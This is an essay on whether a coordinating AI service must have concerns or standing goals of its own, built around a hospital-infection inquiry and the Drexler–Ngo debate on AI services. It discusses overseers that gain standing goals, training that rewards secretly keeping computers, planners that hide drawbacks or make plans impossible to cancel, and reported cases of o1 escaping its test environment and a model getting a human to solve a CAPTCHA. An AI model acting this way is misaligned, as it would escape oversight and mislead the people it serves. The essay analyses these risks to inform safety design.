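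Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He held that we can't limit in advance what could turn out to be relevant. Relevance also depends on the job, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant change is that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

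Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what to look for. A search engine can, in a fraction of a second, find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to think of looking for them. The hospital's software could just as quickly list the infected patients who had surgery on a Monday, once somebody asked about Mondays.

Some researchers, including Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, think philosophers exaggerate the problem. They point out that AI already has techniques for searching very large sets of facts. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a blog post discussing their argument, replies that the set of possible conclusions is infinite, since a robot could go on deducing trivia about the wagon's wheels for ever. But this is a problem only for a system that lists conclusions before choosing among them, and a system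 that recalls a fact when something cues it doesn't need to do that.

Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, likewise argues that slight variations on familiar AI methods can deal with Dennett's problem of ignoring what is obviously irrelevant. Those methods would handle the car park but help less with the pipes, which looked irrelevant until somebody combined two reports.

### From relevance to concern

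The argument that a coordinator needs concerns of its own has four steps:

1. A new problem doesn't come with a list of the considerations that matter.
2. No fixed rule can select them for every problem.
3. Only a being with something at stake can select them.
4. A coordinator of open-ended work therefore needs concerns of its own.

Support for it comes from writers on minds in general, not on the coordination of AI services. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued against relying on rules. If a programmer writes down which facts matter in which context, the system must still recognise its context, and it can do that only from features it already treats as relevant. Which features are relevant depends on some wider context, and so on, in what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts". The hospital could adopt a rule that plumbing matters in waterborne outbreaks, but the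 board wants to know, among other things, whether this outbreak is waterborne.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They attribute relevance realization, the ability to pick out what matters and so turn a vague problem into a definite one, to every organism, down to bacteria. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world" whose contents its designers have defined, while an organism lives in a "large world" where nobody could list in advance everything that might matter.

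Rules of thumb aren't enough for judging what matters in a new problem, because an organism has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a suitable rule. It could search for the best way to limit its search, but that search would need limits too.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms can judge what matters in a new problem because they have goals of their own. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. On this account, real motivation comes from the danger of ceasing to exist, and machines have only the purposes that people give them.

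Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, distinguished between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the skilled handling of representations by a system that doesn't understand what they represent. Judgement requires a commitment to the world itself, which means revising a description when it doesn't match the world.

Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer copying a file to a USB stick. If a trickster swaps the sticks just beforehand, the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith complains that the computer cannot distinguish a particular stick from whatever happens to be in the drive.

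Brian Cantwell Smith also thought that a system must care about getting things right. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes him as saying that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* traces the blunter version, that computers don't "give a damn", to the philosopher John Haugeland.

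### A problem that changes as the work goes on

New problems come without a list of what matters. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) argues that well-structured problems hardly ever occur in the world, and that what we call well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a problem solver. A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for a solution and a defined set of states and moves. Even chess is ill-structured over a whole game, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. But Simon saw no reason to think that machines would need a new kind of mechanism to handle ill-structured problems.

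His main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which the architect "will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it as a constraint. Nobody could list every material and structure the architect might consider. As the architect works, the task brings up things to settle early, such as the building plot and the number of storeys. Later, work on the heating system reminds the architect to consider an indoor temperature of 70°F, the coldest weather to expect and the heat lost through the walls. At any moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-structured problem, but the design as a whole never becomes well structured.

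Simon describes this as two cooperating mechanisms. One is an ordinary problem solver, like the early General Problem Solver program, which compares the current state with the goal and searches for actions that reduce the difference. The other detects familiar features in the current problem, retrieves associated information from memory, and adds it to the problem as a new constraint, subgoal or option. New facts from outside can change the problem in the same way.

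In the hospital, the word "surgery" might bring up hand-washing, which might bring up water. If the laboratory then reports a bacterium that lives in water, "water" and "Monday" together might bring up pipes that stand unused at weekends. Nobody has to list the pipes at the start, and the rules for noticing and retrieving never change.

The argument therefore depends on what "fixed rule" means. A fixed list of what matters would fail on some new problem, but a fixed procedure can produce a different list each time because it works on different memories and findings. Simon noted that the programs of his day lacked a very large store of knowledge to draw on in this way, but language models now have one.

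Simon warns that the procedure tends to neglect connections between subproblems, that later decisions can undo earlier ones without anyone noticing, and that some requirements may never come to mind. Organisations can reduce these risks. He quotes a 1920s account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments helped to settle the details. The naval constructors called in gunnery, torpedo, electrical and other specialists in turn, and round-table conferences settled the conflicts that appeared near the end. Unlike the navy, which knew which departments a battleship concerned, the hospital doesn't yet know whether its inquiry concerns the plumber.

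Something must determine which features a system notices, but it need not be a prior decision about relevance. If experience has linked Mondays with unused pipes, one can trigger the other directly. This is a reply to defenders of the argument who say that retrieval only hides the regress. If the link is a bad one, the system will miss something or waste time.

Dennett observes that people, even very intelligent ones, also overlook large flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards. Fodor replied that human limits don't explain where a system should draw the line between what to consider and what to leave out. That objection matters for a theory of the mind, but the board only needs a coordinator that usually draws the line well and can move it when the results are disappointing.

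Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization but deny that they can capture all of it. They compare this limit with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. If mathematics can't be completely formalised, they see no reason why the world should be. But a formal system that can't prove everything can still prove a great deal, and the comparison gives no reason to think that the hospital's pipes are among the problems algorithms can't handle.

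### A consultant who doesn't care

Suppose the board hires a consultant who charges by the day and will forget the hospital as soon as it pays her. She doesn't care whether infections fall. But she has investigated twenty outbreaks, one of them caused by stagnant water, so she asks about the pipes when she reads the footnote about Mondays. People are commonly paid to identify what matters to somebody else. For example, Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* presents systematic procedures that analysts use to structure ill-defined problems for policymakers.

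One could reply that the consultant is still a living being, with a career and a body to look after, and that she knew dirty water was dangerous long before she had clients. So perhaps a coordinator needs to have something at stake, though not in this particular outcome. But then it is unclear what the stake contributes. Wanting to pay her rent may get her to read the reports, but she checks the plumbing because she remembers the earlier outbreak. Perhaps she remembers it only because it mattered to her at the time. If so, concern explains how she got her knowledge, and the question is whether something without concerns could get the same knowledge another way.

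A stake in the outcome can also distort judgement. A surgeon whose reputation is at risk may be quicker to see the importance of his patients' age than of his own technique. Jaeger and colleagues argue that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals, and that a being that wants nothing cannot realize what is relevant "for you". This is plausible, but the board is asking what is relevant for its patients. Even if nothing can be relevant to someone without goals, it doesn't follow that whoever finds the relevant things must share that person's goals or have similar ones.

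Feedback can also do some of the work that the argument assigns to concern. Suppose the coordinator starts with rough probabilities for the main cause of the rise, based on earlier outbreaks elsewhere. The coordinator judges the laboratory's finding of a water bacterium 80% likely if the water is to blame, 10% likely if the cause is something unlisted, and 5% likely on each of the other explanations. It judges the cluster of Monday operations 50% likely if the water is to blame and 10% likely otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by these figures, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives the following:

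| Main cause | At the start | After the laboratory's finding | After the Monday cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rule | 40% | 22% | 8% |
| Sicker patients | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| Disinfectant | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Water | 5% | 43% | 79% |
| Something else | 10% | 11% | 4% |

The calculation assumes one main cause and that the two findings are independent given that cause. It moves the water from last place to first by a fixed rule, and the result is the same whether or not the coordinator cares about infections.

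With feedback, the rule can reorder the possibilities that a coordinator has thought of, but new ones have to come from memory or from looking around the hospital. If water had not been on the list, its 5% would have been part of "something else", which would have risen from 15% to 54% after the laboratory's finding. The coordinator would then have known that something was probably missing from the list, but not what. The rule also depended on somebody treating the footnote about Mondays as a finding.

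### Borrowed relevance

A language model has never been hospitalized or lost a patient, but it has read many accounts by people who have. Investigators mentioned taps and drains in their reports because they wanted to stop people dying, and a model trained on those reports learns to mention taps and drains too. Mitchell writes that language models "are handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of human text. In her view, chatbots can talk about their desires but have no self with anything at stake.

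On this view, a model gets its sense of what is relevant from people who care. That seems fair, but a sense of relevance learned from others may still be good enough for coordination. The consultant also got much of hers from textbooks and colleagues, and people don't value her advice less because of it.

Judgments about what matters that are borrowed from old cases are least reliable when a new case only resembles them. Dennett discussed earlier systems that relied on stored stereotypes of common situations. They did well when events followed the stereotype or a variation their designers had foreseen, but recovered badly when something unexpected happened. Language models are far more flexible, but the model that sometimes fetched a useless key in Arghal's mazes seems to have made a similar mistake.

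Some considerations may not be in the record. Mitchell retells a children's story in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. She thinks AI still can't deal reliably with whatever its training data leaves out, however much data it learns from. Tests of AI agents on open-ended research are better evidence on this than the philosophical argument. People often handle such situations badly too, but a person who suspects a problem with the pipes can check the basement, while software without a robot or sensors has to send someone.

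Smith's USB stick raises the same issue of contact with the world. Suppose a porter mixes up two racks of samples, so that tubes labelled "Theatre 3" contain water from Theatre 5. A coordinator that sees only the labels will blame the wrong theatre. The usual protections are practices such as sealed tubes, signatures at each hand-over and a second sample when a result looks odd. Smith held that representations keep systems answerable to distant things through "a vast network of social practices". A coordinator can use those practices without caring about them, provided somebody who does care set them up and still checks that they work. If a wrong answer counts as failure at its job, a task-directed coordinator also has a reason to ask for the second sample.

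Smith's idea of judgement included wisdom, prudence and a full consideration of the consequences for other people, as well as finding the right facts. Drossbucket finds it hard to tell which parts of Smith's account describe a specific mechanism and which are a broader vision, so it is hard to say which of a coordinator's tasks need judgement in Smith's sense. Tracing an infection to a pipe may not need it, but deciding how much risk to accept while engineers repair the pipe probably does.

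The argument therefore fails to show that a coordinator must itself care in order to select what matters. It gives good reason to think that relevance depends on somebody's concerns, but these can be the concerns of the patients, the board and the people who wrote the outbreak reports, as long as the coordinator has access to what they know and want and they can correct its mistakes.

### When the client has only half said what it wants

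It is hard for AI services to learn what people want when they haven't worked it out. The board could have asked about the hospital's infections for several reasons, and different facts would be relevant to each.

| What the board wants | What becomes relevant | Where the work might start |
|---|---|---|
| A better place in national comparisons | The official definition and how staff apply it | The coding audit |
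| Fewer patients harmed | Any source of dangerous bacteria | The laboratory and the theatres |
| A defence against lawsuits | Who knew of a risk, and when | Letters, minutes and maintenance records |

A coordinator that guessed the wrong purpose could do excellent work on the wrong subtasks. Text from other hospitals would show what boards usually want, which is a sensible starting guess, but only this board can confirm it. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) lists finding and reformulating goals among the processes involved in ill-structured tasks, so the coordinator should expect to ask the board more than once.

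In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a method for turning half-stated purposes into instructions that people can inspect. They call it intent compilation, after the compilers that translate a programmer's code into a form a computer can run. The method produces four "contracts", which specify what the task is, what evidence counts, which methods the system may use, and who has the authority to act. They call whatever remains unsettled in a contract a "closure gap" and measure it as the probability that the contract is not yet specific enough for the action in question.

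In one example, a user asks the system to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. The system may place a hold on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It must ask for approval if the flight is international, and it must ask for the new meeting time if that is missing.

The kind of gap determines what the system should do next. If the goal is unclear, it should ask. If the evidence is out of date, it should look for newer evidence, and if it lacks permission, it should refer the decision to someone with authority. Thinking harder helps only when the task is clear and the answer is still weak. The more serious the action, the more confident the system must be that all four contracts are in order.

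Suppose the hospital's coordinator is 95% sure of its evidence, its methods and its authority, but only 60% sure what the board wants. If these are independent, the probability that it is right about all four is 0.6 × 0.95³, or about 0.51. That might be enough for taking water samples, which are cheap and harmless, but not for closing an operating theatre. Certainty about the evidence, methods and authority would raise the probability only to 0.6. A short conversation that made the coordinator 95% sure of what the board wants would raise it to 0.81.

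Armesto and Kolb, who work for the software company Taller Technologies, present this as a framework and a research agenda. They haven't yet tested their main hypothesis, that when a task is very unclear, closing the largest gap is a better use of resources than searching further. This is plausible for the hospital, where no amount of laboratory work would reveal whether the board was worried about lawsuits.

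The contracts also depend on somebody foreseeing what information might be missing. The travel system asks about the meeting time because its instructions have a field for it. The hospital's instructions would probably have no field for weekend water use, so nothing would show that this information was missing. The coordinator would still need retrieval and feedback to find the pipes, and would then have to revise the contracts.

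The board may also discover what it wants only when it sees the options. If replacing the pipes means closing two theatres for a month, the coordinator can estimate how many infections the work would prevent and how many cancer operations it would delay. The board might then decide that no cancer patient should wait, which it had never said. The coordinator would then have a new subtask, finding another hospital that could take those patients.

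## Whether the coordinating service becomes the agent

A coordinator that traces infections to the pipes, revises its plan and goes back to the board about cancer patients needs to know a lot about hospitals and keep an inquiry on course for months. Ngo suspected that a service able to do this for any problem would be the agent that Drexler hoped to do without. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo calls this service an overseer, trained to combine other services to perform arbitrary tasks.

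### The overseer argument in steps

The table breaks Ngo's short argument into steps and lists what each step, if true, would show about goals. An episode is one run of a task during training, after which the system gets a score and starts over.

| Step | What it would show about goals |
|---|---|
| Combining services for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world | Nothing, since a system can know a lot and still follow a fixed procedure |
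| Carrying out and monitoring complex plans takes superhuman planning and arbitrarily long episodes | The overseer is task-directed, possibly over very long jobs |
| Training of this kind, across arbitrary tasks, may make the overseer goal-oriented | The overseer has a standing goal, but only if the goal outlasts the job |
| For most complex tasks, some combination of services performs well | Nothing, but an overseer with a goal would have the means to pursue it |

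No step implies that the overseer has anything at stake for itself, so the argument doesn't need a coordinator with its own concerns.

Drexler himself claims that some combination of services will do most tasks well, so he can hardly reject it. Ngo adds that if the claim were false, people would be using a different approach anyway. But the claim implies that better services would let an overseer with a bad goal do more.

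Ngo says the overseer may be dangerous if it is goal-oriented, though he is cautious about how it would come to have a goal. He accepts that training can keep many services bounded, but finds this "much less clear" for one that allocates all the others.

### Broad knowledge and long jobs

Shah answered the point about broad understanding with Drexler's example of a translation system, which may contain a great deal of knowledge but returns only a sentence. In his report, Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge of the world, and that they don't need a formal specification to keep the system to that task. This seems right, so we can't infer that a system has goals just because it has broad knowledge.

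However, the translation example doesn't address the point about long episodes. A translator never has to find out what happens to a sentence after translating it, while the hospital's coordinator sends someone to test the pipes, waits for the result and changes the plan.

An open-ended task differs from a long one because often nobody knows when the work will end, and this can affect how the coordinator plans. In the earlier example, a coordinator could spend 30 days acquiring computers that would triple its daily output. If the job has a fixed limit of 30 days, it would have no time left to use them, so it starts work at once and completes 30 units.

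Now suppose there is no fixed limit, and each evening there is a one in 30 chance that the board closes the inquiry. The job still lasts 30 days on average, so starting at once still yields an average of 30 units. Acquiring the computers first yields about 32.5, because the few long inquiries more than make up for those that close early. Relying on the board to end the job is therefore a weaker safeguard than a fixed 30-day limit, even if the average length is the same.

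The long episodes Ngo describes give a coordinator more reason to gather resources, but that reason comes from the current job and ends with it.

### Wanting in a behavioural sense

Soares has argued that being good at long tasks and having wants are more or less the same fact. He says that an AI system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps reorienting towards it whatever obstacles it meets, regardless of what is going on inside the system. Long tasks are full of surprises, so success at them requires this kind of persistence. He applied the same view to the AI systems of the time, which were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much.

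The claim is hard to deny when wanting is defined this way. A coordinator that gave up whenever the laboratory closed for a week would be useless. But the contractor who refits one operating theatre and then stops also wants something in this sense, so the claim shows only that a good coordinator is task-directed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly objected that agents built on language models already changed course when they met obstacles, and that arguments about the dangers of AI need a stronger sense of wanting.

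Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, described a system that could achieve long-term aims without wanting them in the stronger sense. People wrote the prompts and surrounding software that kept the model on target in the language-model agents of the time, and they could read its intermediate goals as text. He compared the model to an employee who thinks only about the present task, and whose manager cares about later results and keeps redirecting him. Greenblatt thought this would stop being true if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

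Daniel Kokotajlo, defending Soares, replied that such an agent still wants things, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. By then the two sides hardly disagreed about existing systems, but they did disagree about what developers would build next and how much reinforcement learning they would use.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, claims that AI systems tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites.

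Both models found unexpected ways to complete an assigned job, which is good evidence that limiting a system's job doesn't limit the means it uses. A hospital coordinator that broke into another hospital's records to finish on time would be a serious problem even if it stopped working the next day. But neither example shows a goal that lasted beyond the job.

### A plan-maker connected to a plan-executor

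Even if no service has a standing goal, somebody could build a system that does. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised this in 2019 in the discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Drexler had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services, because its abilities would all have to fit into one autonomous, self-modifying system. Wei Dai couldn't see where the extra complexity came from, and asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and give the pair internet access so that they could call other services.

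The connection is a short loop in which the program asks for a plan, carries out the first step, reports the result and asks again. Language models made this easy to try. The writer known as Gwern recalled that in June 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. In 2023 Drexler conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument from complexity.

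Shah replied to Wei Dai that Drexler wouldn't call the result the dangerous kind of agent, because no training process would have directed the whole system toward one goal. Its goal would depend on what somebody asked the planner to do. People could read the plans, compare them with a model of what humans approve of, and change the request, whereas the agent that people fear wouldn't let them change its goal.

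Wei Dai also asked what would happen if someone told the planner to cure cancer. He saw no reason why the planner's bounded task would prevent it from proposing a plan that caused human extinction or deceived anyone who might try to stop the plan. Shah agreed that the plan could include such subgoals, although they would not be goals of the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

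One reason may be that people can edit a plan. If the hospital's planner, told to keep infections as low as possible, includes a step that makes the programme impossible to cancel, the board can cross out that step. The planner has already finished its job, so it won't try to restore it. But this works only if somebody reads the plan. Wei Dai imagined a person in a hurry who removed the part of the planner that wrote for human readers and had it write directly for machines. The executor would then carry out the step that prevents cancellation along with the rest. If the planner and executor also ran in a loop with no end date, together they would have a standing goal, as successive planners with a shared file can.

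McCluskey first replied that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give safely to software. After rereading the report, he thought Drexler would allow senior decision-makers to use a planning service that could handle such goals, and would expect them to restrict access to it. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations develop these services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. McCluskey found the assumption plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

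A planner might also recommend itself for the work. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan uses the available resources as effectively as possible, including the AI system making the plan. If that system is very capable, the best plan may be to have it do the work.

Drexler's report offers a partial answer to the related worry that a planner would manipulate its client. He distinguishes advice optimised to produce results from advice optimised to produce results if the client follows it. For example, suppose the hospital's planner is considering two proposals:

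| Proposal | Infections prevented if the board accepts | Chance that the board accepts | Expected infections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pipes | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Flush the pipes every Monday | 60 | 95% | 57 |

A planner optimised for results would recommend flushing, and could do even better by hiding the drawbacks of flushing from the board. If it were instead optimised for the results a plan would have if the board accepted it, it would recommend replacing the pipes and would gain nothing by misleading the board.

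Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems that tell clients what they like to hear. He also notes that avoiding harmful options depends on how well the system generates and assesses them. If putting the planner in charge of the hospital's water would prevent 120 infections, an honest planner would rank that option first. The board could turn it down, but the planner would have sincerely recommended appointing an agent.

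### Acting to find things out

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (online by 2017) argues that AI systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic. People want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a substitute. A person who approves every step also limits the speed of the whole process.

Systems that act will also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a hard case and which experiment to run next. Suppose the hospital has frozen a water sample every day for 1,000 days. The latest sample is contaminated, and the contamination has persisted since it began. If the laboratory must choose all its tests in advance, it has to test the other 999 samples to be sure of finding the first bad day. If it can choose each test after seeing the previous result, it can start in the middle,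 rule out about half the remaining days with each test, and finish in at most ten tests.

Gwern cites a similar theoretical result. On a simple problem, the number of examples a learner needs grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε if it chooses the examples itself, where ε is the allowed error. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

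The argument about information is convincing, because a hospital coordinator that could never order a test would have to work with whatever data already existed. But the argument supports only a very weak kind of agency. The laboratory's method of halving the remaining days is a fixed rule that takes a few lines of code, and a coordinator that orders whichever test would be most informative is at most task-directed. Gwern's proof is about ability and does not show whether a system keeps its goals after the job is done.

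Gwern lists Drexler's report as further reading for the opposing view, that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a division of labour between tools and agents. He accepted that people would build AI agents, but expected most of the intelligence to come from very large models trained to predict fixed data, which the agents would use. Drexler could welcome this arrangement, because the models supplying most of the intelligence would not themselves act. Somebody would still have to keep the agents using them bounded.

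### Soares's dilemma

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares objects to the whole idea of splitting intelligence into services. He expects that either the services will miss "the heart of intelligence" and so be irrelevant, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a capable AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. He addresses this objection to an "Imaginary Eric", warns that he may be misrepresenting the real Eric, and summarizes his view without arguing for it in full.

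Soares thinks the hard part of alignment is that a system's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. The coordinator is the obvious service to check for this problem, since it needs the broadest understanding.

Drexler replied that he had not assumed limited intelligence. He thought Soares had confused the services model with another argument in the 2019 report, that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are quite natural to set up. On this view, however intelligent a service was, other services would check its work and have no reason to cover for it.

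This is a good answer to the objection that services must be too weak to matter, but a less complete one to the objection that one of them would contain the whole problem. Critics have to recognise a bad plan, and the coordinator usually knows more about the inquiry than anyone who sees only part of it. A critic shown one order for a water test can't tell whether the coordinator has neglected something more urgent. Independent critics would need access to the whole record and enough understanding to use it.

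David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, accepted that one component would have to be very powerful. In his plan, which he also calls an open agency architecture, the first step is to build a formal model of the relevant science. A powerful AI then works on the engineering, and software checks its proposals against a formal specification of the objective. Dalrymple didn't mind the charge that this avoids the central problem, if that means building a system humanity could defer to forever. He thought people would need to solve that problem eventually, but not first.

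Another participant objected that the hard part was building a system that gains new understanding without killing anyone, and guessed that this would happen while the model was being built. Dalrymple expected building the model to mostly consolidate existing science, though he conceded that people would find this hard without help.

Like Drexler's design loop, Dalrymple's approach would suit the hospital's ventilation better than its unexplained infections. If the formal model left out the plumbing, a proof could be valid and its answer still wrong. The specification constrains a powerful component once somebody has stated the problem, but much of a coordinator's work on a new problem is stating it.

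### Who puts the overseer together

Ngo guessed that Drexler would describe the overseer as a set of bounded services, and Shah confirmed that he would make this argument himself. One service might propose plans, another assign the work, a third compare the results with the plan, and a fourth keep the record. But if the third service reports that the plan is failing and the first still rates it as sound, something has to decide between them. If another set of services makes that decision, they may disagree too.

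This regress is harmless if the decisions get easier at each level. Dividing the hospital's inquiry is hard, but choosing whether to continue, make a new plan, ask the board or stop is probably easier. A calendar can determine how often to make that choice. A fixed protocol, a person or a learned policy could make the last decision.

Under a fixed protocol, the system might generate three plans every morning, have critics compare them, and carry out the first step of the best one. In the evening, another service would read all the reports together and list any new questions. If the critics disagreed, the system would refer the matter to the board. The top level of the system would then only follow rules, but it could still deal with new problems, much as the architect in Simon's example can use one procedure for very different houses.

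Under the protocol, the difficult judgement still happens inside the services it calls. One of them has to recognise that the pipes are worth investigating, so it needs the broad understanding that Ngo described, but only for one call. If each call lasts an hour, no service has an episode longer than an hour, even though the inquiry lasts for months. Ngo's inference from complex plans to long episodes therefore doesn't hold for every design.

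The drawback is that each service has to rely on the written record. If the inquiry adds ten pages a day and a service rereads everything each morning, it will read about 40,000 pages in 90 days, compared with 900 for a worker who remembers them. Software can easily read that much. The bigger problem, as in Ought's relay experiment, is that anything nobody wrote down is lost. The protocol also has no way to detect that it is wrong for the problem, so somebody has to watch for that.

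Ngo expected the disagreement to ultimately be about whether an overseer made of bounded services could compete with a unified one. That depends on how well the two perform on real tasks, so arguing about the meaning of "service" cannot settle it.

Putting a person at the top ends the regress, because no one has to assemble a person from services. The system then does contain a coordinator with lasting goals and something at stake, though of a kind that institutions have long experience managing. The AI services are also not doing the whole job by themselves. If the person merely approves whatever the planner proposes, the planner is dividing the task, and the question of who composes the planner comes back.

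Engineers could instead train a policy to choose which service to call next. They then wouldn't have to write rules for settling disagreements, and the policy may find better ways to coordinate than any designer would. But Ngo's concern applies most strongly to this design, because a policy trained on long and varied jobs is the overseer he was worried about. Whether it acquires a standing goal depends on how its developers train it.

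### What training would reward

Suppose an overseer can secretly keep some computers after a job. This costs it 1 unit of work on the present job but gains 3 units on the next. Whether training encourages the habit depends on how developers arrange the jobs:

| Arrangement in training | Effect of keeping computers on the score |
|---|---|
| One job at a time, each with a fresh start | −1 |
| Two jobs in a row with one combined score | +2 |
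| A long series of jobs, scored separately, with computers carried over | +2 per job after the first |

In the last arrangement, each job is scored separately, but an overseer that always keeps computers after a job benefits from them on the next. A developer who chose the overseer with the highest average score would therefore select for this habit without noticing. To prevent this, developers have to give each job a fresh start as well as a separate score.

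If the service starts fresh on each job, training discourages anything that helps only with later jobs. Drexler wrote in emails to Shah that flexible optimisation is usually a strong constraint on what a system does, though many people treat it as the problem. In his summary, Shah compares this to a racecar, which designers optimise for speed and nobody expects to carry passengers as well as a bus.

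AlphaZero taught itself to play Go far better than people, and one commenter doubted that further training would ever make it try to break out and seize more computing power. This is plausible, but it offers little reassurance about an overseer, because AlphaZero can only place stones on a board. An overseer requests budgets and computers as part of its normal work, so it would have many chances during training to learn that having more of them helps.

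Shah observed in 2019 that all existing training techniques produced systems that optimised over a limited period. He still worried about inner optimisers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own, possibly one their developers didn't intend. An overseer trained on 90-day inquiries might learn the goal "reduce infections during this inquiry" or simply "reduce infections". If every training inquiry starts afresh and nothing done in it can affect what happens after day 90, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same scores. The behaviour would differ only in use, when the overseer could affect what happened after an inquiry ended.

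Of Ngo's claims, the one about a standing goal therefore depends most on facts about training. His claims about broad understanding and the power of an overseer hold without such facts, if one accepts Drexler's own account of what services can do. The claim that a good coordinator must adapt its actions to their results also seems safe, although a fixed protocol can leave that adaptation to the services it calls.

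Competition also matters. Soares expects AI systems that aren't split into services to become dangerously powerful before people using services can protect the world from them. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This is good evidence of demand for systems that can finish a job, but weaker evidence of demand for systems with standing goals. For example, a hospital that has found the cause of its infections has little use for a coordinator that keeps investigating.

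Some customers may want the coordinating service to act as an agent. Ngo expected companies to merge narrow systems into one that makes decisions and takes actions, and to give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other ways AI might become a threat. The coordinating service would then get its standing goal from its owner's instructions, so it could have one even if its developers had carefully separated the jobs in training.

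## People as coordinators

The hospital's board can avoid relying on a trained overseer by putting a person in charge of the inquiry. But being in charge can mean any of three jobs. The first is dividing the inquiry into tasks, such as a coding audit, a count by theatre and a check on the disinfectant. The second is choosing a division if several are proposed. The third is approving results, such as the finished audit or a request to close a theatre. One person could do all three and use AI systems only as workers. But the board could still claim that a human was in charge if software proposed and chose the division and a person only approved the results.

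*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts AI agents into five levels by what the user still has to do and names each level after the user's role.

| User's role | Who makes the split | What else the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Asks the agent for help with single steps |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts it and the user edits it | Takes on some of the subtasks |
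| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Gives preferences and expert advice |
| Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
| Observer | The agent | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

A collaborator can rewrite the plan directly, while a consultant can only ask the agent to change it. At the approver level, the agent still shows its plan but proceeds without waiting for comments, so the user no longer divides the task or chooses among ways to divide it.

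The essay argues that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent can stop for advice before every step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. If so, better AI doesn't in itself force the board to give agents more autonomy. But cost and competition might, and Drexler and Ngo disagreed about how strongly.

### Choosing from a menu

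Drexler argued in 2019 that people could keep strategic decisions for themselves without losing much. He accepts that they will hand over many tactical decisions to AI systems, because in missile defence or high-frequency trading, a side that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less definite criteria. For these, he writes, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", and a person can pick one.

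People who deliberate slowly can also act fast if they decide in advance what to do. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, and it includes an immediate counterstrike. The hospital's board could decide in advance that the laboratory may close an operating theatre at once if it finds a particular bacterium in the air supply. If something happened that no strategy covered, a decision maker could quickly choose from a list of good options by gut feeling. Drexler expects such surprises to be rare for people who have had excellent advice.

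He also suggests that a system can draw up the list by applying Pareto criteria, which means discarding an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The system then doesn't need a single score for every outcome. Suppose the hospital's planner has three proposals.

| Option | Infections prevented | Cancer operations delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the pipes now | 100 | 40 |
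| Flush the pipes every Monday | 60 | 0 |
| Close both theatres and send patients elsewhere | 90 | 70 |

Closing the theatres is worse than replacing the pipes on both counts, so the planner can drop it. Choosing between the other two options means deciding whether preventing 40 more infections is worth delaying 40 cancer operations. The board can decide that in an afternoon, and it has more right to do so than the planner.

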